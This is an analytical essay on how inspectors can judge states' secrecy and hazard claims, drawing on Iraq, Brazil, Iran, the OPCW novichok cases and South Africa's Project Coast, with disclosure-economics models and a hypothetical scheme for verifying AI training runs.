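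In Baghdad in June 1996, Rolf Ekéus, the head of UNSCOM, agreed to special procedures for sites that Iraq called sensitive. The inspection team would wait for a senior Iraqi official to arrive, and normally only four inspectors would then go in. Iraq promised prompt access in return. UNSCOM had an unlimited right to inspect, but Ekéus accepted these limits in the hope that Iraq would otherwise let inspectors exercise it.

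The bargain worked badly. Teams still met long delays, and inspectors reported seeing staff remove or burn papers while the teams waited outside. Four inspectors can't find much in a large barracks if the occupants have had an hour to hide or remove material. Iraq later added "presidential" sites, which it wanted to keep closed altogether. In February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, had to negotiate separate rules for eight of them, with diplomats accompanying the inspectors.

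Suspicion of Iraq was reasonable, because it had denied having an offensive biological weapons programme for four years before admitting to one in 1995, and the security services that guarded Saddam Hussein had hidden weapons material. But two later discoveries support part of Iraq's claim. In early 1999 American newspapers reported, and officials acknowledged, that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications. American and British aircraft had bombed several of the same security organisations in December 1998. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up after its invasion to look for weapons, found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no biological weapons left by the later 1990s.

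By the late 1990s, Iraq's security claim was at least partly true, although a few years earlier it had used secrecy to hide real violations. Inspectors who were refused entry had no good way to tell that the reason had changed, and Iraq's past lies had damaged its credibility.

### Brazil's covered centrifuges

Brazil's dispute with the IAEA in 2004 was much milder. At Resende, a state company was preparing to enrich uranium for power stations with centrifuges that the Brazilian navy had developed. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate the lighter isotope, which sustains a chain reaction, from the heavier one. A plant that makes reactor fuel could make weapon material if somebody rearranged the pipes between its centrifuges, so inspectors wanted to see the equipment. Brazil put panels in front of it and said that the design was a commercial secret.

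The claim was plausible. Brazil said its rotors ran on magnetic bearings that competitors lacked, and engineers can learn a lot about a centrifuge from its size and shape. Brazil could also have argued that revealing the design risked proliferation. The network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which had sold stolen European centrifuge designs to Libya, Iran and North Korea, had come to light only months before. Critics thought the panels might hide parts or designs that Brazil had obtained from abroad, and they pointed out that a concession to Brazil would be useful to Iran.

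The agency and Brazil spent most of the year on the narrower question of what an inspector needs to see. An inspector who measures the uranium entering and leaving a plant must also be sure that no hidden pipe diverts some of it in between. That check requires seeing the pipes and valves, but not the rotor. After a visit in October, the two sides agreed in November to keep the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see the pipes and connections around them.

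Nobody outside Brazil has publicly confirmed that the bearings were as novel as Brazil said, so the commercial claim remains unproven. The suspicion of foreign technology was never publicly settled either. The agency did not need to resolve either question, because it had to know whether uranium was going missing and found a way to check that with the panels in place. No such check was possible at North Korea's waste sites, because the disputed evidence was the nuclear material itself.

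### Iran's bombed nuclear sites

Iran's nuclear sites have undeniably been dangerous. Israel attacked several of them between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three on 22 June. IAEA inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw them all for safety reasons, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June 2026 report to the board. In an IAEA statement (2025), Director General Rafael Grossi called the interruption inevitable.

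The agency wants to return and to receive a written account of what happened to the sites and the uranium. Its chief concern is the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent that Iran held when the attacks began. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and reaching 60 percent takes most of the work needed to get there. Grossi accepted that Iran could object, but The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that a state that refuses access must "show why" and can often offer alternatives.

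Iran's first substantial reason was contamination. In November 2025 its ambassador said in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025) that the bombed sites were "likely internally contaminated" and that sending even Iranian technicians there was neither safe nor feasible. Tirone (2025) reported in *UN Watchdog Says Iran's Bombed Nuclear Sites Are Safe to Inspect* that Grossi, before the board took up the matter that month, had called the contamination minimal and said standard precautions would deal with it. No inspector had entered the buildings, so Grossi was estimating from outside. But by early February 2026 satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Although the drivers may only have been protecting the entrance against another attack, they had evidently judged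 the entrance, at least, safe enough to work at.

Contamination also doesn't explain why Iran has withheld information about its fourth declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in June 2025 but has never let inspectors see it. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing started. On 18 February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the plant's design information somewhere else, such as the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation, where reviewing drawings would pose no radiation hazard. War resumed ten days later, which may excuse the lack of an immediate answer, but by June the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was.

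The danger of another attack is a much better reason to limit inspections. On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and hit some nuclear sites. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) told the board in September that safe access was "materially impossible" because of the same danger that had led the agency to withdraw its own people. Najafi argued that the law of treaties excuses a state when events beyond its control prevent it from complying, and pointed out that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of nuclear material in Iran.

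Four Western powers responded in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They conceded that safety concerns had affected inspections but cited the agency's view that no current technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors out. This doesn't fully answer Iran's point, because technical and safety reasons of that kind include radiation and rubble but not the risk of air raids, which one of the four governments was threatening.

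Iran's own conduct is better evidence against the claim that inspections are impossible. It admitted inspectors to the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 1–3 June 2026, although it had reported attacks on the site in March and April, and satellite images showed a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Inspectors returned on 12–15 September, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026). In the autumn of 2025, before the second war, Iran had also given access to almost all the unaffected facilities in Tehran, as the IAEA (2025) acknowledged at the time. Inspectors can evidently visit places under threat when Iran is willing to have them there.

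### Iran's fear of a leak

In November 2026 Iran added a reason that is a strict information-hazard claim. The United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran wrote to the agency about keeping the agency's findings confidential. Iran then told member states that inspection data could reach the United States, which sits on the agency's board, and help it plan attacks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

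Iran's best argument is that the information could leak. An accurate record of where the 60 percent enriched uranium is stored would be close to a target list. Iran doesn't have to show that the agency has leaked before, because the reward gives any inspector or clerk a motive, and a government may exploit an inspectorate without its members' consent, as happened in Iraq. Fear of a leak can justify withholding a written inventory, at least from wide circulation, while danger to inspectors cannot.

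Iran's security concerns still don't justify withholding all information. Iran could ask for a small team of named inspectors and for a report to the board that gives quantities without locations. It has already negotiated a similar arrangement. In September 2025, Grossi and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on inspection and reporting procedures for all declared sites that took Iran's security concerns into account. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November 2025, the day the board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium.

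Iranian officials have also set conditions that have little to do with any hazard. In July 2026, after an interim deal with the United States that Grossi said provided for inspections, a deputy foreign minister said that Iran would decide on inspections only within a final agreement and after progress on lifting sanctions (DW's *Can inspectors return to Iran's nuclear sites?* (2026)). Lifting sanctions doesn't make a site safer to visit, so the condition suggests that Iran is withholding access partly to trade it for concessions. A state might do this whether or not it had moved the uranium.

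In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The board had found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities in June 2025, the day before the first attacks. It had then repeatedly put off the report to the Security Council that the agency's statute requires, according to the sponsors' account in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The referral did not get inspectors access. On 13 November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, and proposed "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back. It was also "increasingly concerned" about the plant at Isfahan, which it had not seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned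 about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran is right that it risks being attacked and that information could help an attacker, but its contamination claim looks exaggerated. Outsiders can't determine whether the refusal also hides a diversion of uranium. Grossi said in October 2025 that he saw movement at the bombed sites but nothing to suggest substantive work (Iran International's *No signs of suspicious work at bombed Iranian sites, IAEA chief says* (2025)). This counts slightly in Iran's favour, although satellites can't see into tunnels and the observation is more than a year old.

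When the IAEA board met on 19 November 2026, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling", and Grossi reported that Bushehr was still the only site his staff had inspected in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack as long as the agency refuses to condemn the American and Israeli strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026).

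## What happened when treaty reports were redacted on proliferation grounds?

Even when a state files a full report, the treaty body or a few governments may remove passages before passing it on, and they can have their own reasons for secrecy. This happened on a large scale in December 2002, when Iraq declared its weapons programmes to the UN Security Council.

### Iraq's declaration of 2002

The Council had demanded a "currently accurate, full and complete declaration" of Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, according to a UN inspectors' report that the Acronym Institute published. Iraq submitted its declaration in Baghdad on 7 December. *Few to See Full Iraqi Report*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that it had 11,807 pages, plus 352 pages of supplements and computer disks, and that about 2,100 of the pages concerned nuclear work.

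The Council's 15 members had already agreed unanimously on how to handle Iraq's declaration. UNMOVIC, the inspectorate that had replaced UNSCOM, would hold the document, and its experts and the IAEA's would screen it for anything that might help someone build a weapon. Hans Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, said that no government on the Council wanted to see anything the others couldn't, and that he would report his criteria for any cuts (UN News' *To prevent proliferation, UN experts to review Iraqi Declaration before sharing it*).

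The plan collapsed within days. PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Disputes U.N. Decision, Inspections Intensify* (2002) says that Secretary of State Colin Powell and National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice reportedly decided not to wait, and that the United States won over the other four permanent members. On 8 December Colombia, which held the Council's presidency, announced that members with the expertise to assess proliferation risks would get the declaration at once. These were the five permanent members: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. American officials took the Council's only complete copy to Washington and made duplicates for the other four.

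Norway's foreign minister, Jan Petersen, objected to his country being treated as a "second-class country", and Syria said the arrangement contradicted "every kind of logic" in the Council. Secretary-General Kofi Annan at first said he had "no problem" with the early release (UN News' *Security Council decides to release Iraqi arms declaration to some members*), but on 11 December he called Washington's handling of the document "unfortunate". The American ambassador, John Negroponte, replied that the United States had "performed a technical service on behalf of the council" by speeding up the analysis, according to MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier* (2002).

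There was a reasonable case for letting only the five permanent members read the full declaration, since all of them already had nuclear weapons. But only about a sixth of it covered nuclear matters, and a government with nuclear weapons could still leak the rest. During that autumn's negotiations, someone had seen a Russian diplomat hand an Iraqi diplomat a confidential draft of the Council's resolution. Limiting access to the five also didn't require making the copies in Washington. Iraq accused the United States of planning to manipulate the documents to justify an attack, and copying them in Washington had made that accusation easy to make. No evidence of tampering emerged, and the inspectors had their own set to compare.

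### What the ten elected members received

Accounts differ on who made the cuts. The Independent's *Leaked report says German and US firms supplied arms to Saddam* reports that American officials vetted the dossier before the other permanent members received it. A British minister, Denis MacShane, told Parliament that the five permanent members could pass on their concerns but that UNMOVIC and the IAEA "alone" would judge what to remove (Hansard's *HC Deb 17 December 2002 vol 396 cc762-3W* (2002)). UN News' *Edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration prepared for all Security Council members* (2002) supports MacShane, reporting that each of the two bodies edited its own portion. Even so, only the five could see the unedited dossier, so only they could lobby the editors in detail.

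Dawn reported that on 17 December the ten elected members collected about 3,500 pages on chemical, biological and missile work from UNMOVIC and about 2,000 pages on nuclear work from the IAEA. RFE/RL (2002) put the edited version at 3,000 pages, possibly counting only UNMOVIC's part. By Dawn's larger figures, the ten received less than half of the original.

The nuclear section, where the proliferation argument was strongest, lost only about 100 pages, while everything else shrank from roughly 10,000 pages to 3,500. Page counts are a crude measure, because blacking out a line doesn't remove the page and the editors may have dropped long annexes that held nothing dangerous. Some technical cuts were plainly justified. Iraq's earlier nuclear declaration contained diagrams and test results on setting off a bomb and building a warhead, and UN officials called the new declaration virtually identical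 to it, according to Fox News' *Iraq Used Many Suppliers for Nuke Program*.

But the editors had also blacked out the names of foreign companies, foreign individuals and some Iraqis. They seem to have worked in a hurry, since a diplomat could still make out the names of some West German and Swiss companies in the 709-page missile section. The edited text also lacked a summary or any statement by Iraq that it had no weapons programme.

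The same diplomat complained that the gaps seemed to have been made by UNMOVIC, the IAEA and the five permanent members, "not by Iraq". But Iraq had itself left the names of its personnel out of several chapters, saying it expected UNMOVIC to ask for them separately (UNMOVIC's *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*). Without a log of the cuts, a reader of the edited version couldn't reliably tell Iraq's omissions from the editors'.

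This mattered two days later, when the Council met to discuss whether Iraq had told the truth. Negroponte said that Iraq's "material omissions" amounted to another material breach of its obligations. Syria's ambassador, Mikhail Wehbe, attended but refused to take part, because the ten couldn't evaluate a text they hadn't received in full (UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier*). The American criticism had some independent support, since Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, also found Iraq's account inadequate. The ten could rely on the inspectors' judgment, but without the full text they couldn't check for themselves whether Iraq had left things out.

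### The suppliers' names

Blix said the companies' names were withheld because, if the inspectors published them, they would "never get another foreign supplier to give them any information". Rolf Ekéus had followed the same policy at UNSCOM in the 1990s. Inspectors asked suppliers what they had sold and to whom, and comparing the answers with Iraq's records often exposed middlemen and front companies. UNMOVIC's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, also asked whether a company should be held responsible if it thought it was selling a fermenter to a brewer (Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful*).

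Jonathan Tucker, a former inspector, told the Los Angeles Times that naming the companies and describing their technologies could give other countries "a road map" to equipment with both civilian and military uses. That is a fair point about a company still selling such equipment, but it is much weaker for the pre-1991 deals that made up most of Iraq's list. It also supports removing the description of a machine more than the name of the company that sold it. David Albright, another former inspector, thought publicity could help prevent proliferation by discouraging companies from dealing with countries like Iraq.

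Council members also wanted to avoid embarrassment. They worried about their countries' companies and suspected that Iraq had named prestigious ones on purpose. In *List Includes US Firms That Aided Iraqis* (Bazzi, 2002), the biological weapons researcher Susan Wright said that companies from all five permanent members were probably on the list, and that publishing it would remind people that the United States had supplied Saddam Hussein even after he used chemical weapons. An American official answered that the issue was Iraq's programme, not its suppliers. That was a reasonable priority for an inspector, but it didn't explain why the names should be withheld from Norway or Mexico.

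The companies' names came out almost immediately. On 17 December, the day the ten received their edited copies, the Berlin newspaper Die Tageszeitung reported that it had seen the original. The Independent reported a count of 150 foreign companies, and Dawn reported that 80 were German and 24 American. Germany was due to join the Council in January and receive only the edited version, so its government would learn less about German companies from the UN than from the newspaper.

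Some of this information was already public. A 1999 UN report had accidentally revealed several suppliers, and a US Senate committee had described American exports to Iraq in 1994. The Associated Press saw Iraq's 1996 nuclear declaration and asked some of the companies named in it to respond. Motorola could find no record of the sale Iraq attributed to it, and another American company said it had never delivered the furnaces listed under its name. These responses are a good reason to check such a list before publishing it, but also a reason to let more people see it, because the companies could dispute Iraq's account only once they knew what it was.

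### The unnamed nerve agent

In 2018 the OPCW was more careful about which information it gave to which audience. On 4 March a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia and publicly called the poison a *novichok*, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. At Britain's request, an OPCW team took its own samples and sent them to independent laboratories.

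The OPCW's public *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical used in Salisbury and noted that it was very pure. The chemical's name and structure were only in a classified report, available to member states. Britain had asked the OPCW to publish the summary and to send the full report to every member, "including Russia" (UK government's *Salisbury incident*). The Secretariat presented the classified report to the Executive Council on 18 April, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). After a second poisoning in nearby Amesbury that summer, the OPCW (2018) again left the name and structure out of its summary.

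In a statement that the United Nations (2018) circulated, Russia complained that Britain had forbidden the experts to name the chemical in public. Russia itself had little reason to object, because it was entitled to the full report and could have its own chemists examine the findings. Members of the public had more reason, since they had to take the identification on trust.

Neither summary gives a reason for the omission, but the likely one is proliferation. The risk was greater than the publicity about novichoks might suggest. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle 2022), a study by a former OPCW official, found that chemists and other writers had published several supposed structures before 2018. These structures contradicted one another, and nobody could verify that any of them was right. If the OPCW had named the Salisbury chemical, it would have shown readers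 which of the published guesses to take seriously.

This secrecy soon conflicted with the treaty's system of declarations. States must declare their work with the chemicals on Schedule 1, the treaty's list of the most dangerous agents, and they can't do that unless the list identifies the chemicals. Novichoks weren't on the list when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions in October 2018. Russia made its own proposals in November. The Executive Council accepted the first set and rejected the second, largely because the Secretariat judged that one of Russia's five elements didn't qualify. Russia and Burundi then objected, which sent both sets to the full conference of member states. Russia revised its proposal, and the conference adopted both by consensus in November 2019.

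The changes took effect on 7 June 2020. McLeish's *Use of novichok agents* describes four new entries: two for large families of novichoks, one for a further novichok, and one covering two families of a different class of agent. Each family entry defines its members by their general structure, so the treaty's public annex now outlines the kind of information that the OPCW had kept out of its summaries. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) identified the Salisbury compound by its code name and noted that states must now declare it.

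The OPCW's summaries still describe a poisoning without identifying the chemical, and the annex that lists these agents does not mention any poisoning. According to Kelle, neither the annex nor the organisation's technical guidance uses the word "novichok". Publishing the structures surely carried some risk, but it did not disclose how to make the chemicals. The benefit of listing them is that any state that makes them for permitted purposes must describe the facility to the Secretariat and accept inspections.

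The listing also let the OPCW say more in public after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020. Navalny was flown to Berlin, where the German authorities limited the OPCW team to taking blood and urine samples. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) said that the poison resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but was not on the list. The Secretariat identified the specific traces found in Navalny's body only in a classified report.

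Other member states seem to have received less information than after Salisbury. According to the OPCW (2020), Germany asked the Secretariat to give them the same summary that it asked it to publish. Russian doctors said they had found no poison of this type in Navalny's blood. The classified results would have helped other governments judge that denial, and the Salisbury precedent suggests that the Secretariat could have shared the results without publishing them.

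### South Africa's Project Coast hearing

In June and July 1998 South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, held hearings on Project Coast, the chemical and biological weapons programme that the apartheid military started in 1981. The evidence bore directly on whether South Africa had broken the Biological Weapons Convention, though the commission wasn't a treaty body. In *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program*, Gould and Folb (2000), who had both worked on the commission's investigation, call these the first public hearings of their kind anywhere.

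Official secrecy had already delayed the inquiry. In 1996 the National Intelligence Agency and General Niel Knobel, the surgeon general who had managed the project, told a few commission officials in a top secret briefing that the programme had been defensive and no longer existed. In January 1997 investigators seized four trunks of project documents after the arrest of Wouter Basson, the army doctor who ran it day to day. The commission then tried twice to summon Basson but held off each time after the agency intervened, the first time partly on grounds of state security. When the full investigation began in February 1998, the commission had four months left.

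Two weeks before the hearing, Nelson Mandela's government asked for it to be held in private. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Special Investigation into Project Coast*, the government was concerned that testimony might spread weapons knowledge, in breach of South Africa's international obligations, and might harm relations with countries that had helped the programme. Its public explanation on 8 June mentioned only proliferation, not the more awkward diplomatic concern (South African Government's *TRC Holds Hearings into Chemical Weapons Programme* (1998)). The government hadn't run Project Coast and said it supported a full inquiry, so it probably wasn't trying to hide the programme.

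The Truth and Reconciliation Commission refused to close the hearing but let a government lawyer attend and object to dangerous disclosures. In *On Resumption on 12 June 1998* (1998), the chairperson explained that the commission had also divided the sensitive documents into two groups. Nobody would use the seven documents in the first group, because the commission thought using them might lead to proliferation. Witnesses could refer to the twelve in the second group, but the public wouldn't receive copies. One document number is listed in both groups.

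The commission chose the exclusions in meetings between Knobel and two of its experts, the pharmacologist Peter Folb and the physician Wendy Orr. Knobel had a conflict of interest, since he had headed the project and now sat on the government's non-proliferation council. At the hearing, though, Knobel wanted to disclose more. He asked to quote from an excluded intelligence report and said he couldn't properly explain some of the remaining documents without the excluded ones. The government's lawyer objected to the detail and offered a closed session as a compromise. A ban on using documents can therefore shield accused officials, but it can also deprive them of a defence.

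The lawyer also said that the intelligence report touched on all of the government's grounds for secrecy, including foreign relations. The relevant pages were among the documents the commission had excluded as proliferation risks. So at least some of those documents also contained diplomatic material, and outsiders can't tell how much of the excluded material was dangerous.

The public evidence was still damning, and none of it required disclosing how to make any agent. It included a list of poisoned items, such as cigarettes and whiskey, that a project laboratory had prepared for security operatives. Knobel conceded that such a list couldn't belong to a legitimate defensive programme. *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002) concluded that South Africa had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, and described documents showing that the country intended to hide stocks of a riot-control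 agent when it signed the chemical weapons treaty in 1993. The commission's final report also described contacts with Taiwan, Israel, West Germany and members of the American programme, despite the government's diplomatic worries.

Secrecy returned afterwards. The South African History Archive files *CBW From* (1998), its catalogue entry for records from the first day of the public hearing, among 34 contested boxes of "sensitive" commission material.

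### Who made the cuts and who could check them

| Report | Who controlled the cuts | Who could read the full text | What the cuts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's declaration, 2002 | UNMOVIC and the IAEA, with advice from the five permanent members | The two inspectorates and the five | Weapons knowledge and the names of suppliers |
| Salisbury report, 2018 | The OPCW Secretariat, with Britain requesting who got which version | Every member state, including Russia | The chemical's name and structure |
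| Navalny report, 2020 | The OPCW Secretariat, with Germany requesting who got the summary | The Secretariat and Germany, on the published record | Details of the traces in Navalny's body |
| Project Coast documents, 1998 | The commission, by agreement with Knobel and the government | The government and the commission's investigators, for most of the documents | Weapons knowledge, and at least some diplomatic material |

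The Salisbury cuts are the easiest to defend because they removed one kind of information, left the main finding intact, and were available in full to the state with the strongest motive to dispute that finding. In the Iraqi case, the governments with full access included those whose companies had the most to lose from publication, and the elected members had nobody of their own who had read the original. Norway might have accepted the blacked-out bomb designs more readily if a Norwegian chemist had been allowed to read the rest.

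## How can a false hazard claim be told from a true one?

Judging a refusal without seeing the withheld material is similar to a problem economists have studied since the 1980s, usually with a seller who knows more than the buyers about the goods. Their models show when silence is strong evidence of bad news and when it is weak evidence.

### What silence reveals

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in 1981 in which almost nobody stays silent. Suppose eleven states each hold a different whole number of tonnes of a banned chemical, from zero to ten. Each may show its stock to inspectors or refuse. Showing it costs nothing, nobody can fake the result, and everyone knows that each state knows its own stock. If all eleven refused, the inspectors would assume that each held the average, five tonnes, so the states with less than five would gain by showing their stocks. The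 average among the remaining states would then be 7.5 tonnes, and those with five, six or seven would show theirs. This continues until only the state with ten tonnes refuses, and the inspectors correctly infer that it has ten.

The reasoning fails if some parties have an innocent reason for silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the company earns. In Dye's model, some managers have no information to release, and investors can't tell them from managers with bad news. A manager whose news is bad enough therefore says nothing. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes the same behaviour among sellers, who "pool" with others who have nothing to disclose.

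In arms control, violators can hide behind honest states that withhold information because it is hazardous. The comparison with parties that have nothing to disclose is imperfect, because these honest states do have information and would be harmed by releasing it. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which disclosure is costly, also predicts that some parties will stay silent. In both cases, the states that withhold information from inspectors include honest states and violators.

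How suspicious inspectors should be of a refusal depends on the mix of honest and violating sites among those that withhold information. Suppose that 10 of 100 sites are in breach and that all 10 withhold information. If 30% of the 90 honest sites also withhold because of real hazards, that adds 27 sites, and the probability that a withholding site is in breach is 10/37, or 27%. An inspectorate that treated every refusal as proof of a breach would be wrong nearly three times in four. If the inspectorate offers safer forms of access, such as information barriers, and honest withholding drops to 5% while all 10 violators still withhold, the probability rises to 69%.

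| Sites in breach, out of 100 | Honest sites that withhold | Expected number of withholding sites | Chance that a withholding site is in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 37 | 27% |
| 10 | 5% | 14.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 30% | 30.7 | 3% |
| 1 | 5% | 5.95 | 17% |

The last two rows show that where breaches are rare, most refusals are honest even after the inspectorate has removed most of the honest reasons for refusing.

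The calculation also assumes that violators keep refusing. If a safer form of access is too weak to detect their violations, some will accept it and pass, as the maker of an unlisted nerve agent could under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If five of the ten violators did this, they would be cleared, and the chance that a site still refusing access was in breach would fall from 69% to 53%.

### When a false claim stops paying

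An inspectorate can also discourage false claims by having someone review a share of them. Let G be what a state gains from a false claim that succeeds, and L what it loses if a review exposes the claim. Reviewers examine a share r of all claims, chosen at random, and recognise a false one with probability d. The chance of exposure is then r × d, and a false claim stops paying when the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

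r × d × L > (1 − r × d) × G, which rearranges to r > G / (d × (G + L)).

If the loss from a detected false claim is four times the gain from an undetected one, and reviewers recognise every false claim they examine, they need to examine just over 20% of claims to deter false ones. If they recognise only 80% of the false claims they examine, the threshold rises to 25%. At the same 80% rate, it is 62.5% if the loss equals the gain, and if the loss is less than a quarter of the gain, even reviewing every claim wouldn't be enough.

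The last case is realistic. A government may think a hidden weapons programme is vital to its survival, which makes G very large, while L depends on what other governments will do. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and took 15 months to refer it to the Security Council. A state that expects a slow or divided response will give the penalty less weight.

Raising the penalty also has a drawback, because reviewers make mistakes. If reviewers examine a quarter of the 37 withholding sites, recognise 80% of false claims and wrongly reject 5% of true ones, they will expose an average of two violators a round and wrongly reject 0.34 honest claims, or about one every three rounds. If the higher penalty then deters all but one of the violators, expected exposures fall to 0.2 a round while wrongful rejections stay at 0.34, so most of the states that reviewers rule against are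 honest. The better the system deters violators, the more it needs a second review before punishing anyone. Without one, an honest state might release dangerous information for fear of being disbelieved.

### Why honest states refuse

The 30% in the example is invented, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives reasons to think that honest refusals are common. In the paper's model, one state may arm in secret while a rival monitors it. The rival needs enough access to catch cheating, but the same access can show it how to fight more effectively, for instance by revealing a base's defenses. If the rival learns too much, it would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to keep an attack unattractive.

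In any period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then sees the new weapon. If the attempt fails, monitoring detects it with probability τ. The cheating state therefore loses the benefits of the deal with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 10% and τ is 50%, this probability is 55%. More access raises τ, which makes cheating less attractive, but it may also raise the rival's expected payoff from a conflict. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this side effect, some imperfect level of access would always support a deal, however tempting the weapon.

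The British government gave a good example of an honest refusal between the world wars, when it resisted the inspections that a general disarmament treaty would have needed. The Admiralty noted in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers also feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. Because they were hiding weakness, releasing an accurate stock figure in disguised form would not have helped them.

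Iraq is a harder case. Coe and Vaynman draw on captured recordings in which Saddam Hussein and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with the regime's security. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2002 American intelligence concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the weapons programmes continued. But because the same service had both guarded Saddam and hidden the programmes, obstruction at its buildings could have served either purpose.

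Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that Iraq would otherwise have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. That seems too strong. By their own account, Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and a government with such a plan has a reason to resist permanent monitoring even when it has no weapons stockpiled.

Governments can also be wrong about their own secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then decided that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. Soviet political leaders came to believe that their military opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, in effect using a pretext on its own government. Both sides then accepted narrower inspections for the INF Treaty, including a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type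 without revealing the design of permitted ones. In a later book, Vaynman argues that states that expect deception can become willing to risk intensive verification after political change at home, such as a new leader. Inspectors may therefore learn more from a refusal about the present leadership than about what is in the building.

Inspectors should ask what else a site contains. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between openness and security to be mild at a civilian plant with few other secrets and severe at a base that also houses other weapons or a leader's bodyguards. The banned activity matters too. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, whereas the explosives testing needed to build a bomb could take place at many military bases and pass for conventional work. Honest refusals should therefore be more common under a ban on building bombs than under a ban on making their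 fuel.

### Declaring AI training runs

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this argument to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computation on specified chips, and the run would have to be monitored. Companies and data centres would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for managed access if they didn't match.

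Daley's main claim is that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Better analytical tools would help the secretariat detect an undeclared run, but would also let it infer more about a laboratory's methods from the same records. A log that a state could safely share one year might reveal a training technique the next. In the worked example, the rate of honest withholding would rise again from 5%, so each refusal would be weaker evidence of a breach. Chips that can prove how they were used without revealing the training process would have the opposite effect.

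AI also lacks the physical distinctiveness that made some weapons easy to monitor. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive where the two uses look alike. Exempt AI research is an extreme case of this similarity.

Daley assumes, but doesn't claim to show, that both governments want warning of each other's progress. If a lead in AI gave a lasting advantage, the leading government would have little reason to join. Even willing governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgments. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests,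 the kind that required such inspections.

### What reviewers find when they read the secrets

The fullest figures on disputed secrecy claims come from the US government's classification system. A member of the public can ask an agency to release a classified document and appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) if the agency refuses or takes too long. The panel's members are government officials from the National Security Council, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the State, Defense and Justice departments, so most of them work outside the agency that made the claim.

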